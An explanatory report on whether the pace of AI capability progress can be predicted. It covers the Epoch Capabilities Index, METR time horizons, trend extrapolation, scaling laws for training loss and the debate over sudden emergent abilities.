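# Can the pace of AI progress be predicted, and could several large advances come in one year?

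## What is a large advance in AI, and how is the pace of progress measured?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how fast AI systems will gain abilities and when they will reach particular ones. Forecasters extend past trends, survey experts and model what drives the gains. Governments and AI companies use the forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The simplest forecasts assume that next year's progress will be similar to that of the last few years. Predicting whether several large advances could come in one year is harder, especially if they come from better software, which a company can run on the chips it already owns. The answer depends on what counts as a large advance, and AI progress has no natural unit of measurement.

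### Models, compute and benchmarks

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code, answer questions and operate other software. A developer produces one through a training run, in which chips in a data centre process the training data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define the frontier as the models that beat all earlier ones at release.

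Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. Models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Once every new model scores near 100%, researchers can no longer use the test to tell which is better or by how much. A harder test replaces it, but scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on the old one.

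Many charts of AI progress use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles every year forms a straight line on this scale instead of an ever-steeper curve. The scale suits compute because, in the data of Ho and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute brings roughly the same gain in ability. A developer who wants steady progress from compute alone therefore has to keep multiplying it.

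### Hardware, software and effective compute

A developer can add physical compute by buying more or faster chips, or by training for longer. Software progress consists of better algorithms, data and training methods, which improve results on the same hardware. Ho and colleagues measure it by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given ability. If last year's methods took 300 units of compute to reach some score and this year's take 100, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

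Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A developer who uses 4 times the compute with methods 3 times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute, and should get a model about as good as the old methods would have produced with 12 times the physical compute. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up, so each can be assigned a share of the gain. In this example, the extra compute accounts for about 56% and the better methods for about 44%.

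Growth in physical compute is much easier to estimate than gains from better software. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the estimates in Ho and colleagues range from no annual gain in efficiency to a fiftyfold gain. Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Ho and colleagues make that assumption because they lack the data to test it.

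### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about forty benchmarks to get around the saturation of individual ones. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several, and gives every model one score. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Going from 130 to 150 corresponds to a rise from 7% to 87% on a mock version of a well-known school mathematics competition, and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a far harder set of problems. Epoch AI intends ten points to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. A single score also hides uneven skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark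 than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one involving images.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time the work would take a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The model itself is usually several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

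Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their growth is measured in doublings. In the original data of METR (2026), horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, one doubling corresponded to about five points on the index. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the measurements are imprecise. For example, METR (2026) cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

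### Years of prior trend

Both measures can show that one model is ahead of another, but not whether the gap is surprising, which depends on how fast models were already improving. AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, accounts for this by converting a gain into time. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last data point by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the time that actually passed. The result is how many years ahead of the earlier trend the new point is.

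In this report, an advance in AI is large if it puts progress at least one year ahead of the prior trend within about three months. For example, if an index has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 130, and a new model scores 142.5 three months later, the gain of 12.5 points would have taken 15 months at the old rate. The model is therefore one year ahead, which just meets the threshold. The threshold is a convention. AI Impacts recorded only jumps of ten years or more, but the technologies it studied often had decades of records, while consistent measurements of language models go back only a few years.

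The Forecasting AI Futures blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months later, at more than eight months of earlier progress. Subtracting those two months leaves a lead of a little over six months, about half of what a large advance requires.

The measured size of an advance can depend on the shape the analyst assumes for the earlier trend. Suppose that a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then reaches 32 a year later. An analyst who assumes yearly doubling would put the last value one year ahead of the trend, while one who draws a straight line through the first four values, with an average rise of 2.3 a year, would put it more than nine years ahead. AI Impacts chose the shape of each trend by judgement, leaning towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases, and separately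 marked the jumps that clearly broke an established trend.

### Steps and accelerations

A step is a one-off rise above the trend, after which the old rate of progress may resume. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate. The invented index can continue from 130 in either way:

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| One step worth a year, then the old rate | 130 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
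| Acceleration to twice the old rate | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |

The step and the acceleration produce the same score at the end of year 4. By year 6, the step is still one year ahead of the prior trend, while the acceleration is three years ahead. An observer in year 4 with only annual figures can't tell which has occurred, and the two lead to very different forecasts. To handle this, AI Impacts kept its estimate of future progress unchanged after one jump and generally started a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

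The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a jump in ability and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight possible curves forecast four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no speed-up, and the other three are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming.

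Epoch AI later estimated the two rates on the ECI at 6 and 14 points a year. Its fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, so by this measure the step was too small to count as a large advance. The faster rate widened the gap by another 4.7 points within about seven months, and the gap kept growing after that.

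Detecting an acceleration early means accepting false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data and found that, with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When the data contained no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Two meanings of several advances in a year

"Several large advances in one year" can mean several distinct steps within the year, or a total gain equal to several years of progress at the old rate, whether it came in jumps or smoothly. On the invented index, where the usual gain is 10 points a year, a year with three additional steps of 10 points each ends 40 points up and fits both definitions. A year in which the index climbs evenly by 40 points has no steps and fits only the second. So does a year with the usual 10 points and a single 30-point step.

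Estimating the probability of several large advances in one year requires choosing a set of past cases, a minimum size for an advance and a time window, then counting how often such advances occurred. A lower minimum size raises the count, so a claim about "several breakthroughs" cannot be checked unless it states the minimum size. To estimate the probability of several years' progress in one year, researchers have to measure growth rates on a scale that stays consistent before and after the pace changes.

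Arguments about AI research speeding itself up mostly concern growth rates. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. METR found a more modest speedup when it investigated Anthropic in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The finding is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers its unreleased models. Since October 2025, the AECI has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth could reach that rate without any single large advance.

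People already disagree about how to interpret those numbers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the commentator thezvi grants that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He argues that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, distinguishing a single jump from an acceleration requires evidence from systems that most outside researchers cannot test.

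### What a forecast aims at

The average pace of progress over the next year or two is the easiest thing to predict, because it draws on many models from several companies, and some of the errors in individual scores cancel out.

To predict when AI will gain a particular ability, such as carrying out a research project unaided, a forecaster needs to know both the pace of progress and the point on the scale at which the ability appears. That point is often unknown until a model reaches it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that in 2013 the trend in speech-recognition scores might have supported a fair estimate for 2015, but gave no sign that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,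 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

The date of a breakthrough, meaning a new method that changes the trend itself, is the hardest thing to predict. A trend line includes the average effect of past breakthroughs but doesn't show when the next one will come. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in frontier models using data up to the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models appeared, and their projection was slightly too low for the following year. A forecaster can still estimate the probability of a breakthrough in the coming year from how often they have happened before.

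## How far ahead can a trend line predict AI capability?

A forecaster can plot the best models' scores against their release dates, fit a line and extend it. These lines have been a rough guide for six months to a year ahead, though their forecasts were too low in the two clearest checks. Beyond a year, the forecast depends mostly on which years of data and which curve the forecaster chooses, and the public record is too short to show which choices are right.

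### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has to turn scattered test results into one scale before anyone can draw a line through them. In the method that Ho and colleagues devised for this, each model has a single ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point.

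Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's (on its high setting) at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, the two models would score less than 1% and about 20%. The same 1.05-unit gap in ability therefore produces very different pairs of scores on the two benchmarks.

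Nobody can observe models' abilities or benchmarks' difficulties directly, so a computer estimates them all together, adjusting the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so the estimated difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high.

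The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so any steady rise in the resulting abilities over time is not built into the method. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that one original unit equals about 24 ECI points, judging by the two models that anchor it.

### The line through the record-holders

To measure the pace of progress, Ho and colleagues fit a straight line to the abilities of only those models that set a record at release. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years puts the best model at about 4.4 units in October 2028.

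To make a score of 4.4 easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues convert it into a time horizon. Among models with both measurements, the score closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the score. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks. The formula converts a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, close to a year of full-time work for a person.

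The interval is wide, even though it assumes that the straight line holds for three years. The confidence interval on the slope, 0.45 to 0.67, reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the average rate from past data. A prediction interval, the range in which a future model's score should fall, has to be wider because individual models scatter around the line and the trend itself can change.

The trend changed in 2024. Ho and colleagues ran a backtest, which checks a method against past data it did not see, and their projection from data up to September 2024 came out slightly too low. Every model that set a record over the following year was a reasoning model. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible one for a straight line, so the test was harsher than a typical year would be. Still, one test over one year is weak evidence for a three-year forecast.

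Ho and colleagues fit a trend line to the whole record, allowing its slope to change once. The fitted slope rises in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecast that kept the old slope would fall behind by another 0.34 units each year, nearly a full year of progress at the old rate.

Anyone forecasting now faces the same choice. Over three years, slopes of 0.55 and 0.69 produce forecasts about 0.4 index units apart. That gap is a nearly fivefold difference in time horizon under the conversion formula.

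### From pass and fail to a time horizon

METR's measure also starts with a logistic curve, but with human working time as the scale of difficulty. The test suite that METR has used since January 2026 holds about 230 tasks, which take a skilled person anything from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records whether it passes or fails. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices:

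chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and therefore the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours, while a slope of 0.6 gives about 1.2 hours.

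METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line, which assumes a constant doubling time. On data up to March 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also rejected an S-curve, which levels off, because the data showed no slowdown yet and tiny changes in the measurements would therefore greatly change the estimated plateau.

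### One record, three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, noted that growth since 2024 might be faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A later starting year makes the estimate more current but bases it on fewer models.

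The choice greatly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours in March 2026. With a doubling time of 196 days, that horizon would double 1.86 times in a year, growing by a factor of 2^1.86, or about 3.6, to 44 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 2 years | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | about 160 hours | 24 months |
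| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | about 570 hours | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours | 11 months |

After one year, the projected task lengths range from about one working week to five. After two years, they range from a month of full-time work to well over a year and a half. The fastest projection is 4.7 times the slowest after one year and 22 times after two, because the difference in growth rates compounds. The disagreement looks smaller when the projections are compared by date, since all three reach a 160-hour task, about a month of work, within one to two years.

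In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. Doubling every seven months, as in the long-run trend, would have produced growth of about 2.4 times. Even doubling every four months, which the paper had raised as a possibility for 2024, would have produced only 4.8 times. Extending the long-run trend therefore underestimated the growth by a factor of about 2.5, although it correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially or faster.

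In the same note, the author warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

### How firm is the starting point?

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every success curve a little too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which moves a forecast by about a month if horizons double every 89 days. The January doubling times predate the correction.

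METR then tested how much its other choices mattered. Using different but reasonable success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The standard curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the easy failures.

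A few tasks can also account for much of a model's measured horizon. Excluding tasks whose text is public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models moved by only 5 to 10%. The drop came mainly from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine. Even so, an analyst could defensibly have used only the private tasks, and would then have started every projection 40% lower.

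METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were anywhere from 6 to 24 hours, the one-year projections would range from 22 to 412 hours. That range is too wide for a 95% interval because it combines the extremes of two separate uncertainties. The uncertain starting point spreads the projections more than the choice of doubling time does for about the first eleven months, after which the doubling time matters more.

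Long tasks are also scarce. None in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026, on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The three doubling times imply horizons of about 15, 17 and 19 hours at that model's release, two months after Opus 4.6. The suite's measurements are too unreliable above 16 hours to show which of the three was right.

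Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human completion time. The refit showed that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the conversion formula of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, at its high setting, about 46. Between early 2023 and the end of 2024, then, the best models crossed most of this easier range. That one-time gain may explain some of the fast growth in trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024.

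### Which curve should a forecaster extend?

Epoch AI examined the shape of the trend more systematically in its study of acceleration, comparing eight shapes on four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The shapes were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen over time, ranging from nearly straight to a hyperbola.

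A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the shapes by how accurately they predicted later results. It fitted each one to the early part of the record, measured its errors on the later models, then added one more data point and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-holders or including every major release, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

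The separate lines for reasoning models did best on every measure except WeirdML, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on that setting in training. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change of pace.

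The winning shape depends partly on hindsight. In 2026, Epoch AI knew to give reasoning models a separate trend line. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 didn't have that category, and a forecaster today doesn't know which new type of model will need its own line next.

The near-tie among the other curves causes more trouble as the forecast gets longer. Suppose that an index is rising at 14 points a year. One forecaster extends a straight line, while another uses a hyperbola that has the same slope today and reaches infinity in four years:

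| Time ahead | Gain on the straight line | Gain on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 8 points |
| 1 year | 14 points | 19 points |
| 2 years | 28 points | 56 points |
| 3 years | 42 points | 168 points |

The two forecasts differ by only one point at six months, which would be hard to detect among individual models, but they differ greatly at three years. Epoch AI measured errors only up to twelve months ahead, so its comparison gives good guidance on short forecasts and very little on long ones.

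More data of the same kind would improve the forecast slowly, but a forecaster can also look at what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, the gain over three years would shrink from 1.65 units to 0.9. They also note that AI systems could instead speed up the research behind the trend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a plateau, continued progress at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. A line fitted to dates can't show which of the trend's drivers will change.

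### When the tests themselves change

Connecting capability to its causes requires data on both, and few AI systems have public data on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the evidence available on 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely disclose compute. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. All the models with published weights had one, but METR had not measured any of them.

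The gap rules out most attempts to predict time horizons from compute. As Costa accepts, it affects a simple trend over time less, because that needs only scores and release dates. But such a trend can't show what would happen if the growth of compute slowed.

Costa also found that revising a benchmark can stretch its scale, which directly affects trends over time. Test designers make such revisions when they correct faulty questions or replace saturated tests. He compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original task suite and the larger one it adopted in January 2026. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. When METR switched suites, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Stretching the scale by a factor of 1.2 would alone reduce 165 days to about 137,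 so the change of tasks could account for most of the apparent speed-up. The new suite may well be the better measure, and seven models are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

Costa calculates that comparisons this small reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and that detecting one of 10% would take between 23 and 31 models measured on both versions. He also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The estimated stretch ranged from about 1 to 2 depending on the mathematical scale he used for the scores.

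The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the audit had the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. Any flaw in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52 results, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. These proportions describe the results Costa selected for a single-author preprint, not the whole field. The ECI draws on many more benchmarks, although they lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

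AI companies hold fuller records, but outsiders cannot always check them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Work that is hard to score

METR extended its measurements in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. The update added tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff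 judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. That is harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. A trend measured on checkable tasks may therefore continue for years without predicting progress on tasks that are harder to check.

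The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real tasks is already diverging from the trend line. He uses OpenAI data on the length of real internal research tasks that its models complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than projected by extensions of METR's trend or by AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a rival trend, and Naam had little comparable information from Anthropic.

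His argument fits METR's earlier findings. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A forecaster who extends METR's original line to a 160-hour horizon is predicting success on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. To predict when AI could do a month of ordinary research, the forecaster would also need to know how far AI performance on real work lags behind its performance on the tests, and whether that gap is growing.

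## Why is training loss easier to predict than what a model can do?

Before paying for a large training run, a company can train much smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from their results to estimate how good the large model will be. This works very well for training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but much less well for scores on particular tasks, which can stay near zero as models grow and then climb steeply.

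### The scaling law for loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 10%, the loss is 2.3; if p is 50%, the loss is 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

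When developers scale up a fixed training recipe, the loss tends to follow a simple law:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute. L0 is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because many sentences could continue in several ways. The rest of the loss, a × C^(−b), shrinks as compute increases. The number a sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

Suppose that L0 is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.1, with C counted in multiples of a small training run. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the removable part by about 21%:

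| Compute | Removable part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 2.10 |

Extending a pure power law, without L0, through the first two rows gives a predicted loss of 1.97 at 10,000, which is too low. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* charts both kinds of fit on real training runs, and the fit without L0 also predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

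Loss is easier to forecast than task scores for two reasons. It averages a huge number of predictions, so the random variation in each one cancels out. It also reflects partial improvement. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, even though it would still almost always choose a different token.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of the law. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

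Outsiders could not check the runs behind that claim, but an open project has since produced a similar result. Marin, a team that publishes its models and training methods, registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes to a smaller model in the series.

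Even loss forecasts need wider error margins than they usually get. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when a forecast goes beyond the compute of past runs.

OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Pass rates do not follow the loss law directly, so OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems and fitted a power law to that average. OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered it before GPT-4's training finished.

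This method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Forecasts for the excluded problems would have revealed the most about new abilities.

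OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Earlier models' performance on it had declined with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if models performed at chance level below some scale and well above chance beyond it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts one of their examples, in which accuracy on modular arithmetic (calculating with remainders, as on a clock face) began to rise suddenly after 10^22 training operations. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists others,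 including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It also notes that Ganguli and colleagues worried dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring created much of the abruptness. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can jump while the probabilities a model gives to correct answers rise smoothly.

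A task that needs ten correct steps in a row shows how this happens. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and final, it completes the task with probability p^10. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
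| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

Between the second row and the fourth, accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, while success on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%. If the examiner marked each step, the score would rise only from 8 to 9.5 out of 10. The smallest model has a 0.6% chance of completing the task on each attempt, so on a test of 100 such tasks it would score zero more often than not. Whole-task scores would therefore show no ability at first and then rapid growth, even though the error rate per step halved from each row to the next.

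### What scoring leaves unexplained

Partial marks can make progress easier to predict, but the jump in whole-task success still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A program with one fatal error in ten lines doesn't run, so giving it partial marks doesn't make it more useful.

The explanation also doesn't give the date of the jump in advance, because a forecaster would need to know how fast accuracy per step is improving and how many steps the task has. At 95% accuracy per step, a model completes a ten-step task 60% of the time and a twenty-step task 36% of the time. Real tasks rarely come with a count of steps, and a model that can correct its own mistakes doesn't follow the formula.

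Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because the score also depends on the probability that a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the unpredictability of these tests to this dependence. A model can raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and still get the question wrong if its probability for one of the wrong answers has risen to 35%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of all the options will change.

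Some abrupt changes may also be real changes inside the model. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* describes theories in which a network forms a new internal mechanism or combines skills it had already learned separately. Its results fit that idea, but they cover too narrow a range of models to settle the matter. On the Hindsight Neglect task, models first got worse and then better, which no scoring rule that simply rewards higher accuracy per step can explain.

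### Forecasting task scores from smaller models

Later research has shown that the link between loss and ability depends heavily on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if the mix of training data stays fixed, even when their sizes or designs differ. But the curve relating loss to ability varies greatly between tasks, and on some tasks lower loss doesn't always mean a better score. A developer that changes its training data between models can't assume the old curve still applies.

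In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that the relationship between loss and task performance closely fit a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, even after a suitable transformation of the scores. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

More flexible methods do better on tasks where models already show some ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its token-by-token losses. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the logarithm of accuracy follows a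 power law in compute if the ratio of training data to model size stays constant. OpenAI's approach to HumanEval was similar.

Scores near zero remain the hardest to predict, because they show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by making the tests easier in measured amounts. In one version, they showed the model a worked solution with a chosen fraction of the words hidden. In another, a stronger model influenced each word of the answer. Small models that scored near zero without hints scored higher with them, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint.

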